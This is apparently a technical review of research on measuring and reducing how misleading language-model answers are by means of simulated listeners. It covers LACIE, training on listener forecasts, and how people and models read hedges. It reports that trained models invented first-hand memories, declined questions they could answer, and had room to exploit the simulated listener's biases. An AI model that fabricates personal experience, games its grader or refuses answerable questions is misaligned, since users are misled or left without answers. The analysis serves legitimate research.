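Some of those estimates look wrong. In a printed example, a nutritionist advises a patient who wants to eat more protein and has no interest in exercise. The nutritionist's first reply is only about protein, yet afterward the patient's estimated beliefs about exercise and hydration drop from 1 to 0. All the estimates then match the patient's stated preferences, so the model may have estimated what the patient wanted instead of what the patient believed. Later the patient remarks that exercise "has its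 benefits", but in the final estimate they still believe that it does not boost energy. That error accounts for half of the conversation's score of 0.33.

In another example, a charity worker gets a score of 0.25 for a conversation that is mostly about a planned community kitchen in Kenya. Abdulhai and colleagues attribute the score to the worker's omissions, which supposedly led the donor to think the charity had already helped 100 children. But the donor already believed this before the conversation, according to the estimates. The score comes from changes in two other beliefs at the last reading. In one of these changes, the donor stopped believing in the kitchen.

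Three printed examples are too few to show how common such errors are, and some would cancel out over thousands of conversations. The prompt for the model that produced the estimates apparently included the true features. This could have moved its guesses closer to the truth and made speakers look less misleading than they were.

The reported averages also need careful reading, because Abdulhai and colleagues rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1. Raw scores in the house task generally ranged from −1 to 0.5. If the rescaling stretched that range evenly, a raw score of zero would become 0.67, and the task's average of 0.42 would mean buyers ended up, on average, better informed than they started.

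### The argument for substitution

The case for replacing human listeners with simulated ones depends on four premises.

1. The aim is to find out what an assistant's intended users come to believe.
2. Simulated listeners form the same beliefs as those users, or at least rank answers in the same order.
3. This also holds in conversation.
4. It still holds when developers train a speaker against the simulated listeners.
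5. So developers can use simulated listeners both to measure how misleading an assistant is and to make it less so.

The first premise states a goal, and someone who cares mainly about honesty could reject it, because a lie is dishonest even if nobody believes it. The premise also commits the researcher to particular users. A simulated reader tuned on thirty science and engineering students can at best represent similar students.

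The two versions of the second premise support different conclusions. Suppose people's average misleadingness score is −0.05 for assistant A and +0.02 for assistant B, while simulated listeners give −0.12 and −0.04. The simulated listeners rank the assistants correctly, so a developer can use them to choose A. But the developer would be wrong to conclude from B's negative simulated score that B informs people. The ranking can also be wrong. A listener that responds only to tone would give the same score to two assistants that sound equally sure, even if most people would recognise one assistant's answers as absurd. A later section covers several studies that tested this premise by giving people and models the same texts.

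Simulating a listener is harder in conversation because the listener's questions affect what the speaker says next. If a simulated buyer never asks about the garage, the seller may have no occasion to lie about it, and the conversation will look more honest than one with a real buyer who does ask. A separate section covers tests of simulated users in conversation.

The fourth premise can fail even if the second holds for ordinary answers, because training reinforces whatever answers the simulated listener scores highly, including those it scores highly by mistake. Even without training, selecting answers by simulated score raises that score more than the human one. Suppose the two scores are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.3, and a developer picks the best of ten answers by simulated score. On average, that answer is 1.54 standard deviations above the mean on the simulated score,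 but only about 0.46 above it on the human score.

Soós and colleagues tried a mild form of such selection. They trained a news-writing model on articles that their simulated reader had learned from, then tested the new model's articles on people. Readers achieved 77.7% of the possible improvement, compared with 71.9% for articles from the strongest rival system. The difference was just significant (*p* = 0.048), and the raw gain in correct answers was not significantly larger. The rival was also a different kind of system, not the same model trained on unfiltered articles, so the simulated reader may account for only part of the difference. Soós and colleagues did not use the simulated score directly as a training reward, and they warn that doing so could make a model overfit to the simulation's quirks. Abdulhai and colleagues did train a speaker directly on belief misalignment, and their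 results are covered with the other experiments on training against a listener.

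## Fine-tuning a speaker on whether a listener accepts its answers

Developers can use a simulated listener to train the speaker as well as to score it. LACIE (Listener-Aware Calibration for Implicit and Explicit confidence), the 2024 method whose listener judges trivia answers by their tone, was an early attempt. It trains the speaker on whether each answer was right and whether the listener accepted it.

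The speaker's reward has to depend on both whether the listener accepts an answer and whether the answer is correct. Rewarding acceptance alone would teach the speaker to sound sure of everything, and if only correctness counted, it would have no reason to sound less sure when it is wrong. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) points out this second problem in the reinforcement learning that developers now use for reasoning models, where the reward depends only on whether the final answer matches the reference.

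### Building the training data

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues built their training data as follows.

1. They took 10,000 questions from TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions with an answer key.
2. Mistral-7B, a small open model from 2023, answered each question ten times in one or two sentences. The prompt asked it to convey how confident it was and why. Random sampling made the ten answers differ.
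3. A follow-up prompt extracted the short final answer, usually one to three words. It counted as right if it exactly matched one of the phrasings in the key.
4. Mistral-7B, now as the listener, accepted or rejected the text with that short answer masked, using the 0.66 threshold.
5. The researchers compared answers to the same question two at a time and recorded which was better.

The threshold discards much of what the listener reports. It ranks a right answer that the listener accepts with probability 0.67 above one at 0.65, but treats right answers at 0.67 and 0.99 as equally good. Training on the listener's full probability forecasts avoids this.

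### Four answers, six pairs

Suppose the question is who was Australia's first prime minister. It was Edmund Barton, and Alfred Deakin came second. The speaker produces four replies:

- "It was Edmund Barton, no doubt about it." (right, accepted)
- "Perhaps Edmund Barton, but I'm guessing." (right, rejected)
- "It was Alfred Deakin, no doubt about it." (wrong, accepted)
- "Perhaps Alfred Deakin, but I'm guessing." (wrong, rejected)

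Four replies make six pairs. LACIE's ranking gives a preference in five of them and a tie in the sixth.

| Pair | Preferred reply | Lesson for the speaker |
|---|---|---|
| Sure of Barton, unsure of Barton | Sure of Barton | Sound sure when right |
| Sure of Deakin, unsure of Deakin | Unsure of Deakin | Sound unsure when wrong |
| Sure of Barton, sure of Deakin | Sure of Barton | If you sound sure, be right |
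| Unsure of Barton, sure of Deakin | Unsure of Barton | Needless doubt is better than a convincing error |
| Unsure of Barton, unsure of Deakin | Unsure of Deakin | If you sound unsure, be wrong |
| Sure of Barton, unsure of Deakin | Neither | None |

The fifth kind of pair is odd. It makes sense as a ranking of the listener's decisions, because rejecting Deakin was correct and rejecting Barton was a mistake. But the training changes the speaker's words, so this pair makes "Perhaps Deakin" more likely and "Perhaps Barton" less likely, even though the second gives the listener the right name. The harm was probably limited, because the third kind of pair pushes the other way just as often. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues kept 2,757 pairs of each kind, the number available for the rarest, for a total of 13,785.

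The ranking puts caution above helpfulness. It prefers a right answer that the listener rejects to a wrong one that the listener accepts. It treats "sure of Barton" and "unsure of Deakin" as equally good, though only the first gives the user an answer. The listener accepts the preferred reply in two of the five kinds of pair and the other reply in three, so the balanced data also push the speaker slightly towards sounding unsure, whatever it knows.

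The ranking only puts the outcomes in order, but Stengel-Eskin and colleagues gave them point values in the instructions for the later human test. They told annotators that they would earn 1 point for accepting a right answer or rejecting a wrong one, lose 0.5 for rejecting a right answer and lose 1 for accepting a wrong one. Take a speaker that is right 55% of the time, as Mistral-7B was before training, and cannot tell which of its answers are right. If it always sounds sure and the listener always accepts, they earn 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.10 points per question. If it always sounds unsure and the listener always rejects, they earn 0.45 − 0.5 × 0.55 = 0.175. Under this scoring, accepting all of such a speaker's answers is better than rejecting them all only if it is right more than 57% of the time. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues call their ranking conservative and acknowledge that it may not suit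 applications where usability matters more than safety.

### Direct preference optimisation

The pairs then go into *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), a standard method for training a language model on comparisons. It makes the preferred reply more probable relative to the other one, measured against the model before training. For a preferred reply *w* and a dispreferred reply *l*, the loss is

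−ln σ( β [ ln(π(*w*)/π₀(*w*)) − ln(π(*l*)/π₀(*l*)) ] )

Here π is the probability that the model in training assigns to a reply, π₀ is the probability the original model assigned to it, and σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^−*x*) converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The constant β controls how close the model stays to the original.

Before training, the two models are identical, so the bracket is zero and the loss is ln 2, or 0.69. If training doubles the probability of "unsure of Deakin" and halves that of "sure of Deakin", the bracket becomes ln 4 and, with β = 1, the loss falls to 0.22. Further changes in the same direction reduce the loss by less and less. DPO needs no separate reward model. The listener judges all the answers before training starts, so the speaker has less room to discover answers that exploit the listener's weaknesses than it would with a method that collects new verdicts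 during training.

### Results with the simulated listener

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues tested the trained speaker on 1,000 new trivia questions, using the same Mistral-7B listener that had labelled the training data. The table gives averages over three training runs. The correctness-only speaker learned from pairs in which a right answer was preferred to a wrong one, regardless of the listener's judgment. The last row shows a method by Tian and colleagues that prompts the model to state a numerical confidence, without any training.

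| Speaker (Mistral-7B) | AUROC | ECE | Precision | Recall | Gave no answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.54 | 0.15 | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.8% |
| Trained on correctness only | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 8.9% |
| Trained with LACIE | 0.74 | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.55 | 25.3% |
| Prompted for a confidence score | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.95 | 3.3% |

Before training, the listener's acceptance probabilities hardly distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Training on correctness alone helped only a little, so most of the gain came from including the listener. The same was true on average for the untuned "base" versions of Mistral-7B, Llama3-8B and Llama3-70B, where AUROC was 13 points higher with LACIE than with correctness-only training.

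The gain was smaller for models tuned for chat. For the chat version of Llama3-8B, correctness-only training reached an AUROC of 0.71 and LACIE 0.72, though LACIE's recall was much better (0.83 against 0.56). The chat version of Llama3-70B was the most capable model in the study and the one most like a commercial assistant. For that model, the confidence prompt, which needs no training, did about as well as LACIE, with an AUROC of 0.69 against 0.70 and a precision of 0.81 against 0.79.

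When Llama3-8B replaced Mistral-7B as the listener during training, the Mistral-7B speaker reached an AUROC of 0.65 instead of 0.74. The speaker still improved, and Stengel-Eskin and colleagues conclude that the method is robust to the choice of listener. But nearly half of the gain disappeared, so part of it may have depended on the speaker and listener being the same model.

### Learning to say "I don't know"

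After training, Mistral-7B declined to answer a quarter of the questions, although none of the replies in its training pairs did so. It seems to have generalized from hedging to not answering at all. It mostly declined when it should have, as the untrained model had been right on 33% of the declined questions and 62% of the rest. When the researchers sampled 40 answers per question from the untrained model, its answers also varied more on the declined questions.

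Still, a third of the declined questions were ones the speaker could have got right. One asked which number-one single came from Diana Ross's album *Diana*. The untrained model correctly named "Upside Down", but the trained model replied that it was not familiar with her work. After training, Mistral-7B answered 45% of all questions correctly, down from 55%. Per 1,000 questions, the simulated listener accepted about 141 fewer wrong answers and 117 fewer right ones.

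Declined questions also complicate the calibration result, because Stengel-Eskin and colleagues left them out of the ECE. As they argue, a reply without an answer has no meaningful probability of being correct, but excluding these replies means that the speakers' ECEs are computed on different questions. Suppose a listener gives every answer a probability of 0.60. Across all the questions, the untrained model is right 55% of the time, for an ECE of 0.05. On the questions that the trained model still answers, the untrained model is right 62% of the time, for an ECE of 0.02. Dropping the hard questions thus lowers the untrained model's ECE by 0.03, which equals the whole improvement in the table, without changing any of the remaining answers. Computing every speaker's ECE on the questions that all of them answered would show whether training improved calibration.

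The listener's acceptance probabilities are better evidence that the wording itself improved. Before training, they averaged about the same for right and wrong answers. After LACIE, the average was clearly lower for wrong answers.

The speaker was also tested on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions about common misconceptions, which it had not trained on. The share of answers that other language models rated truthful rose from 27% to 55%, compared with 39% for correctness-only training, while the share rated informative fell from 99% to 90%. A plain "I don't know" usually counts as truthful but uninformative. Since the uninformative share rose by only 9 points, such replies can explain at most about a third of the 28-point gain in truthfulness.

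### The test with people

All of these scores come from language models, so Stengel-Eskin and colleagues ran a small test with people. They took 100 trivia questions, half of which the untrained Mistral-7B had answered correctly, and collected answers from both the untrained and the LACIE-trained speaker. Five annotators from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, accepted or rejected the answers in what the instructions described as a trivia game with a teammate. Because the test was about wording, the researchers excluded questions whose answer the annotator already knew, which left 79 for the untrained speaker and 78 for the trained one.

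The first three rows below are the published counts, and the others follow from them.

| | Before training | After LACIE |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 31 | 30 |
| Right answers rejected | 6 | 7 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 32 | 17 |
| Wrong answers rejected | 10 | 24 |
| Overreliance | 76% | 41% |
| Underreliance | 16% | 19% |
| d′ | 0.27 | 1.10 |

The number of accepted errors fell from 32 to 17 with the trained speaker, a statistically significant drop of 47%. Both speakers gave 37 right answers to the questions in the analysis, so the trained speaker did better because its wording made its errors easier to recognise, not because it knew more.

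The sample is large enough to show that there was an effect but too small to show how large it was. If the decisions are independent, the 95% interval for the fall in overreliance runs from about 15 to 55 percentage points. The finding that people kept accepting right answers is also uncertain, because acceptance fell by 3 points with an interval from a 15-point rise to a 20-point fall. With the simulated listener, recall fell by 21 points, from 0.76 to 0.55. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues take the human result as a promising sign that this loss does not carry over to people, but with only 37 right answers per speaker, it might have gone undetected.

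Five people made all the decisions, so the decisions were not really independent. One unusually trusting annotator could have affected a large share of the counts. Other Mistral-7B training runs might have given different results. The researchers did not show people any answers from the Llama models.

Another problem is how the researchers selected annotators. Candidates first judged four answers, two that sounded confident and two that clearly did not, and only those who made all four expected choices could take part. The main task included similar checks, and the researchers removed anyone who failed one. Such checks are a normal way to keep out careless workers, but they also remove people who pay little attention to tone, so the remaining annotators resembled the simulated listener. The test shows that LACIE's wording works on people who judge by wording, but not how well those people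 represent an assistant's users.

The annotators' instructions were also slightly inconsistent. Annotators were told to reject any answer less than 50% likely to be right, but they would score more points on average by rejecting any answer below 57%. The points had no effect on pay, so this probably made little difference.

### Tone and invented memories

LACIE's advantage over methods that train a model to state a number is that it also covers confidence that an answer conveys indirectly. A reply can sound sure because it is blunt, because it gives details or because the speaker claims a personal experience. When the researchers labelled 100 answers without knowing which model had written them, they found that the trained speaker gave slightly more detail than the untrained one when it was right and less when it was wrong. It also hedged more when it was wrong. Asked which Michelle Pfeiffer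 film got a boost from the song "Gangsta's Paradise", the untrained model confidently named the wrong film. The trained one thought it was a Batman film but said it was not too sure. (It was *Dangerous Minds*.)

The trained speaker could also be rude. It answered that Pearl Harbor was attacked in December, with 100% confidence and the explanation "Pearl Harbor. Duh." Stengel-Eskin and colleagues concede that people may not want a rude teammate, and leave politeness to future work.

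A more serious objection is that LACIE can reward invented memories. Before training, the model had answered the same question correctly and said it was confident because it remembered reading about the event in school. That claim is false, since language models don't go to school, but it helps the listener reach the right belief about Pearl Harbor. LACIE's ranking therefore favours such claims whenever the answer is right. The LACIE paper argues that training should reduce these stories in wrong answers, but acknowledges that it does not address their being untrue. It suggests that a developer could penalise them when building the training pairs. A listener score could also catch them if it included a proposition such as "the speaker has first-hand knowledge of this".

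### A listener that ignores what it knows

Another objection is that real listeners have knowledge of their own. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues reply that people usually ask a question because they do not know the answer, so they judge the response mostly by how confident it sounds. This is reasonable for obscure trivia, but less so when people can partly check an answer, for example when a recipe calls for a cup of salt. Training a speaker on tone does not reward it for giving reasons that such a person could assess.

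Masking the answer at least removes a bias that the instruction to ignore prior knowledge did not remove. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) asked models how confident they were in each of the four options of a multiple-choice question. The four figures should add up to 100%, but they added up to between 135% and 243% when the user had supplied the answer, and to between 198% and 315% when the answer appeared as the model's own. A listener that judges answers from a copy of itself could have the same bias, and would then accept too many answers.

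Models may also read expressions of doubt differently from people. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) compared the probabilities that language models assign to such words with a benchmark that combines 20 studies of people. The models ranked the words in much the same order as people did but gave them higher probabilities, with the largest gap for "possible". If a model reads "possible" as 50% and people read it as 40%, a speaker that learns from the model to say "possible" about answers that are right half of the time will leave people too doubtful. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) offers a partial remedy, a small model that converts a hedged sentence into a confidence score, with a version trained on people's ratings of such sentences. It could replace a listener that is only instructed to respond to tone.

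### Later methods

LACIE's numbers are now mainly of historical interest because they describe small open models from 2023 and 2024. Much of the later work on confidence drops the listener and trains the speaker's stated confidence directly. *ConfTuner* (2025), which cites LACIE, trains models to express their confidence in words. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) has the model state a probability *p* with its answer and gives it a reward of 2*p* − *p*² if the answer is right and −*p*² if it is wrong. This reward is the negative Brier loss plus a bonus of 1 for a right answer. The bonus does not depend on *p*, so the model's expected reward is highest when it reports its confidence honestly.

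The reward also avoids a tie like LACIE's, because a right answer with full confidence earns 1 and a wrong answer with no confidence earns 0. The speaker therefore earns more by knowing the answer than by admitting it doesn't. After training, the model gave much lower confidence to its wrong answers. But readers may still misjudge an answer whose stated confidence is calibrated, so researchers would still need to test the answers on listeners. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) studies rewards of this general kind.

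Training may not always be necessary. In *REHEARSE* (Fang, Zhao et al., 2025), models played a game in which they stated their confidence, were scored with a proper scoring rule, and then got a summary of their over- or underconfidence to use on new questions. This cut average ECE by 58% across four models and three benchmarks without changing the models. Like the effect of the confidence prompt in the LACIE study, this suggests that part of the problem is how models report what they already represent about their reliability.

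Other methods also train on acceptance but change what the listener knows. In *RLHS* (2025), a language model simulates what the user would do with an answer and how that would turn out, and the evaluator gives feedback only after seeing the simulated outcome. An answer that sounds good but leads to a bad purchase then loses its advantage, at least if the simulation correctly predicts how the purchase turns out.

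In *prover–verifier games*, a strong model (the prover) learns to write solutions that a weaker one (the verifier) can check. The verifier can follow the steps of a solution and find the mistake, whereas LACIE's listener never sees the answer and has to go by tone. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), Kirchner and colleagues found in 2024 that this training also made solutions easier to check for people with limited time. The training can make the prover less accurate, because one model has to be both correct and easy to follow. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) leaves the solver unchanged and trains a second model to rewrite its solutions so that the verifier can check them. The rewritten solutions were easier to follow and no less accurate, though the paper leaves a larger test with human readers to future work.

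## Fine-tuning a speaker on the forecasts its listeners make

LACIE records only whether a listener accepts or rejects an answer. Band and colleagues instead train the speaker on the listener's forecast, the probability the listener gives to each possible answer. Their speaker writes paragraphs containing many claims, so accepting or rejecting a whole paragraph would make little sense.

### Calibrated for a listener

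A user sends the speaker an open request *q* and gets back a text *z*. Later the user faces a related question *x*, whose true answer is *y*. As before, the function *f* represents the user as a reader, and *f*(*x*, *z*) is the user's forecast of the answer given the question and the text. For example, a doctor might ask for a case report and then have to decide what the patient has. If the doctor reads the report and assigns probability 0.2 to condition A and 0.8 to condition B, those probabilities are the forecast.

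The speaker is *linguistically calibrated* with respect to *f* if these forecasts are calibrated across the questions, answers and texts that occur. The definition has a stronger or weaker form depending on the kind of calibration. *Distribution calibration*, the strongest, requires for every forecast *p* and every answer *y* that

Pr(true answer is *y*, given that *f*(*x*, *z*) = *p*) = *p*ᵧ

Among all the cases where the doctor ends up giving condition A a probability of exactly 0.2 and the other condition 0.8, condition A must be the right answer 20% of the time. *Classwise calibration* applies this test to each answer separately. *Confidence calibration* applies it only to the answer the listener thinks most likely, so when listeners give that answer a probability of 0.8, it must be right 80% of the time.

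The definition matters because calibrated forecasts support good decisions. Band and colleagues rely on a theorem by Zhao and colleagues (2021) about people who pick the action that looks best under a calibrated forecast. On average, these people correctly predict their losses, and no other rule for turning the same forecasts into actions would give them lower losses. Under confidence calibration, this holds for the choice between giving the favourite answer and saying "I don't know".

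Suppose a listener loses 1 point for a wrong answer and 0.25 points for saying "I don't know". If the speaker is right 63% of the time and the listener is certain of everything it says, the listener expects to lose nothing but loses an average of 0.37 points per question, more than if it always said "I don't know". A calibrated listener answers only when the answer it considers most likely has a probability above 0.75, so it never loses more than 0.25 points per question on average.

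### The log-score reward

The reward is the logarithm of the probability that the listener gives to the true answer:

reward = ln *f*(*x*, *z*)ᵧ

Suppose that after reading a text, a listener assigns a probability of 60% to A, 30% to B and 10% to C. The text's score is the natural log of the probability assigned to the true answer, so it is ln 0.6 = −0.51 if A is true and ln 0.1 = −2.30 if C is true. If a text leads the listener to assign only 1% to the true answer, its score is ln 0.01 = −4.61.

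The table compares this text with a bolder and a vaguer one, for a speaker whose knowledge really does support 60%, 30% and 10%.

| Listener's forecast (A, B, C) | Reward if A is true | If B is true | If C is true | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, 30%, 10% | −0.51 | −1.20 | −2.30 | −0.90 |
| 90%, 5%, 5% | −0.11 | −3.00 | −3.00 | −1.26 |
| 34%, 33%, 33% | −1.08 | −1.11 | −1.11 | −1.09 |

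The bold text scores best in 60% of cases, but it scores so much worse in the others that the honest text has the higher average. Rewarding the plain probability given to the true answer would favour certainty, as scoring by plain distance does.

Because the log score is strictly proper, the reward is highest only when the listener's forecast equals the true distribution of answers. For a trivia question, that distribution puts all the probability on one answer, so only a speaker that knows the answer can reach the maximum. While a speaker is unsure, it gets the most reward on average by conveying its real chances of being right, and learning the answer would raise the reward further.

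The log score has no lower limit, so during training the researchers treated any probability below 0.0001 as 0.0001, which kept the log-score part of the reward from falling below −9.2. They evaluated the finished speaker on accuracy and expected calibration error (ECE) rather than the log score.

### Turning agreement into confidence

The training data are built from TriviaQA, which LACIE also used. A commercial language model rewrites each trivia question as an open request, such as one for a paragraph about the classic book whose young hero hides in an apple barrel aboard a ship. The original answer, here *Treasure Island*, serves as the answer key.

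This conversion makes the method practical but narrows what it trains. Under the definition, the user may later face any related question, but in the training data the question is always the one in the request. The speaker therefore gets no reward for accuracy in the rest of the paragraph and no penalty for omissions unrelated to that question. A speaker that left the gearbox fault out of a paragraph about a used car would lose reward only if the question were about the gearbox.

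The speaker is Llama 2 7B, a small open model from 2023 that does not express doubt by default. Band and colleagues teach it to do so through *summary distillation*. Before this training, the model writes eight different paragraphs for each request. Claude 2, also from 2023, merges them into one paragraph and gives each claim a confidence based on how many of the eight contained it. If six of them name *Treasure Island*, the summary might give it a 75% chance. The researchers then fine-tune Llama 2 on 10,000 requests paired with such summaries, so that it writes them directly.

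Agreement among samples is only a proxy for reliability. An error that the model makes consistently will appear in all eight paragraphs, and the summary will present it as certain. The later reinforcement learning can correct this because it compares the listener's forecast with the answer key.

### The surrogate listener and its penalties

Reinforcement learning requires a forecast for every paragraph the speaker tries. Asking people would be far too slow, and using a commercial model would be expensive. The researchers therefore had Claude make forecasts for training examples and trained two smaller models to imitate it. One lists every answer the paragraph mentions, and the other assigns a probability to each. Together they form the *surrogate listener*, which gives zero probability to any answer the paragraph does not mention and so cannot infer anything from what the paragraph leaves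 out.

Because the second model rates each answer separately, nothing forces the probabilities to add up to 1. A paragraph could leave the surrogate at 0.9 for A and 0.9 for B, and earn −0.11 whichever is true. The researchers remove this loophole by subtracting

λ × |1 − sum of the probabilities|

With their setting of λ = 5, the paragraph loses 4 points. They prove that any λ above 1 makes the reward strictly proper again. Multiplying a correct forecast by a factor *Z* gains ln *Z* and loses λ(*Z* − 1), and ln *Z* is never more than *Z* − 1.

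Another penalty keeps the speaker close to the model that came out of summary distillation, so that it doesn't drift into texts that the surrogate misreads. It subtracts

β × ln( π(*z* | *q*) / π₀(*z* | *q*) )

where π and π₀ are the probabilities that the speaker in training and the distilled model give the paragraph. Averaged over the speaker's paragraphs, the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models. With β = 0.1, a paragraph that training has made about 22,000 times more probable loses one point. That sounds lenient, but a paragraph has more than a hundred words, and small changes in each word's probability multiply.

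The speaker then trains for 1,500 steps with *proximal policy optimisation* (PPO), a standard algorithm that gradually adjusts a model towards outputs that get higher rewards. At each step, the speaker writes paragraphs and the surrogate makes forecasts from them.

The effect shows in answers to a question about what Hiram Percy Maxim, who also invented the muffler for cars, invented for guns. The correct answer is the silencer. A version of Llama 2 trained only for accuracy confidently credited him with the Maxim machine gun, which his father invented. The speaker trained on forecasts gave a 50% chance to the Maxim gun, 25% to the silencer and 25% to "the machine gun". A reader who took the answers literally would give the silencer no chance after the first answer and a 25% chance after the second, for a reward of −1.39.

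### Results

The table compares three versions of Llama 2 7B. Each cell gives accuracy, then ECE. Accuracy is the share of the listener's favourite answers that were right, except for biographies, where it is the share of claims that were right.

| Test | Trained for accuracy | Summary distillation only | Distillation, then forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, simulated listener | 63.3%, 0.367 | 61.0%, 0.166 | 64.7%, 0.108 |
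| TriviaQA, human listeners | 59.6%, 0.404 | 57.4%, 0.163 | 60.1%, 0.116 |
| SciQ (science exams), simulated | 56.1%, 0.439 | 54.9%, 0.313 | 56.9%, 0.213 |
| BioASQ (biomedicine), simulated | 38.0%, 0.620 | 38.5%, 0.389 | 38.9%, 0.342 |
| Biographies, simulated | 39.9%, 0.601 | 44.5%, 0.301 | 46.8%, 0.266 |

Training on forecasts reduced ECE in every test without reducing accuracy. The improvement over the accuracy-trained speaker is harder to interpret, because the simulated evaluation assumes that a listener is 100% sure of any answer stated without a hedge, so that speaker's ECE equals its error rate. Readers who had learned to be about 63% confident in its answers would have an ECE near zero. The improvement over summary distillation, from 0.166 to 0.108, does not depend on this assumption.

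A speaker could also get a low ECE by sounding about 65% sure of everything. A plot of accuracy against confidence rules this out. On TriviaQA, the trained speaker's confidence covered a wide range, and its accuracy rose with its confidence.

On new subjects, the fine-tuned speaker was still better calibrated than the other versions, but its expected calibration error was twice as high on science exams as on trivia, and three times as high on biomedical questions. If all the error on the biomedical questions was overconfidence, listeners were on average about 73% sure of answers that were right 39% of the time.

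For the biographies, Claude 2 split texts about 500 people into separate claims and checked them against Wikipedia. The speaker had never trained on this task, which tests confidence statements throughout a text. However, the comparison somewhat overstates how well it did. Band and colleagues say the two versions that express confidence were more accurate because they made less precise claims, which are more often true. One such claim is that a racing-car designer's work "helped teams achieve success on the track".

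GPT-4, a much larger model, answered 78% of the TriviaQA questions correctly, with an ECE of 0.220. Asking it to state probabilities hardly changed its ECE (0.212), but showing it eight examples of summaries with confidence statements reduced the ECE to 0.119. A small model can thus be better calibrated than a far more knowledgeable one, although prompting achieved most of the improvement without training. All these models date from 2023.

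### Is reading easy?

The case for using a surrogate listener rests on the claim that reading is "not a fundamentally hard task". That is surely right for a text that says "I estimate there is a 75% chance it is *Treasure Island*", because the listener only has to copy the number. Most of the trained speaker's confidence statements about its main answer give a number.

In the test with people, annotators received the question, the paragraph and the correct answer. They reported the probability that the paragraph gave to its top answer, and whether that answer was right. They were told to read literally and ignore anything they already knew. Because they had the correct answer, their reports show what the text stated, not what they would have come to believe from reading it.

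The researchers also screened the annotators with two tests that used unambiguous examples. Of 117 candidates, 32 passed the first test, and the 15 who did best on the second joined the study. During the main task, the researchers dropped five people whose agreement with Claude had fallen below 0.40 on Cohen's kappa, a measure that corrects for chance agreement. Removing people who disagree with the simulated listener is bound to make human and simulated listeners look more alike.

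Even so, the annotators and Claude often read different confidence levels from the same paragraph.

| Speaker | Correlation between two people | Correlation between a person and Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Trained for accuracy | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| Summary distillation only | 0.719 | 0.618 |
| Distillation, then forecasts | 0.886 | 0.626 |

The first row is high because nearly everyone read unhedged text as 100% sure. On the final speaker's paragraphs, people agreed with each other much more than with Claude, though the researchers compared people with each other on only 5% of the examples. The overall ECE was still almost the same for human and simulated listeners, at 0.116 and 0.108, so the differences on single paragraphs evidently balanced out. The overall ECE may be enough for a developer comparing two speakers, but the differences matter in reinforcement learning, which scores each paragraph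 separately.

### What "possible" means to people and to models

Most assistants hedge in words, and people disagree widely about what those words mean. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) cites studies in which people read "possible" as anything from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. People also take the same expression to mean a higher chance when the event is common or has severe consequences.

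Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, asked 94 Americans to interpret 14 expressions of uncertainty in sentences such as "Sonia believes it is unlikely it will rain today". Participants gave the probability they thought the speaker had in mind, in steps of five points. The statements concerned strangers' pets and flights, so that participants' own knowledge would not interfere. Two people chose the same probability for the same expression only about 18% of the time, and a typical person's average for an expression differed from the group's by about 9 points.

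Seven of the ten language models that Belem and colleagues tested matched the group better than individual people did. GPT-4's average readings were 4.6 points from the group's. But the models' readings varied less than people's, so a model listener can represent the average reader of "probable" while understating how much readers differ.

This spread lowers a speaker's average score. Suppose an answer is right 70% of the time. If the speaker says "70%" and everyone takes it at face value, the average log score is −0.61. If it says "probably", and half its readers take this as 0.9 and half as 0.5, the average reading is still 0.7 but the average log score is −0.73. A reward averaged over varied listeners would push a speaker towards numbers, while a listener that always reads "probably" as 0.7 would give both answers the same score.

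A worse problem was that the models' estimates of what a speaker believed depended on whether the statement was true. Belem and colleagues repeated the experiment with general-knowledge claims, half true and half false. The models were still asked what the speaker believed, so the truth should have made no difference. But the six best models' average estimate was 7 points lower for false claims, a much bigger difference than people showed. For "possible", the gap was 49.5 points. The models tested were from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may separate the speaker's belief from their own more reliably.

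If a simulated listener has this bias, it will make vague hedges look informative. Suppose a speaker puts "possibly" before every answer and is right half the time. A person who reads the word as a 0.42 chance of being right gets an average log score of −0.71, slightly worse than always forecasting 0.5. A model listener that can already answer the questions correctly, and reads the word as 0.67 before right answers and 0.17 before wrong ones, scores −0.29. The word gives no information about which answers are right, but training would reward the speaker for using it. Band and colleagues' speaker probably had little opportunity to exploit such a bias, because a percentage leaves less room for interpretation.

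Newer models still read probability words on their own differently from people. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, put "possible" at about 51% on average, compared with 37% in the human benchmark. Band and colleagues had Claude score biographies using a table from a 1990 study of people, which lists "possible" at 30%. A biography's calibration score would therefore depend on whose reading a researcher adopted.

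The experiment also tested whether models are consistent with themselves by having each one turn a number into a word and later turn that word back into a number. GPT-5.5 was off by 4.5 points on average, Mistral-7B by 27.0 and Llama3-8B by 27.7. Answering 50 every time would give an error of 25. Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B are about the size of the model that Band and colleagues trained to assign probabilities. Their model learned from Claude's forecasts, so it may well do better, but a model of this size without such training is a poor choice of listener for hedged text.

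### What a speaker's own hedges are worth

How a model interprets "possible" is a different question from how often it is right when it uses the word. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares how often models are right when they hedge with how people read those hedges. The paper compiles a table of 115 expressions, each with a value based on an average of 336 human ratings, and uses it to convert the hedges in models' answers into probabilities. These probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones better than chance in seven of eight combinations of model and question set. In the eighth, GPT-4o on grade-school mathematics, they did worse than chance.

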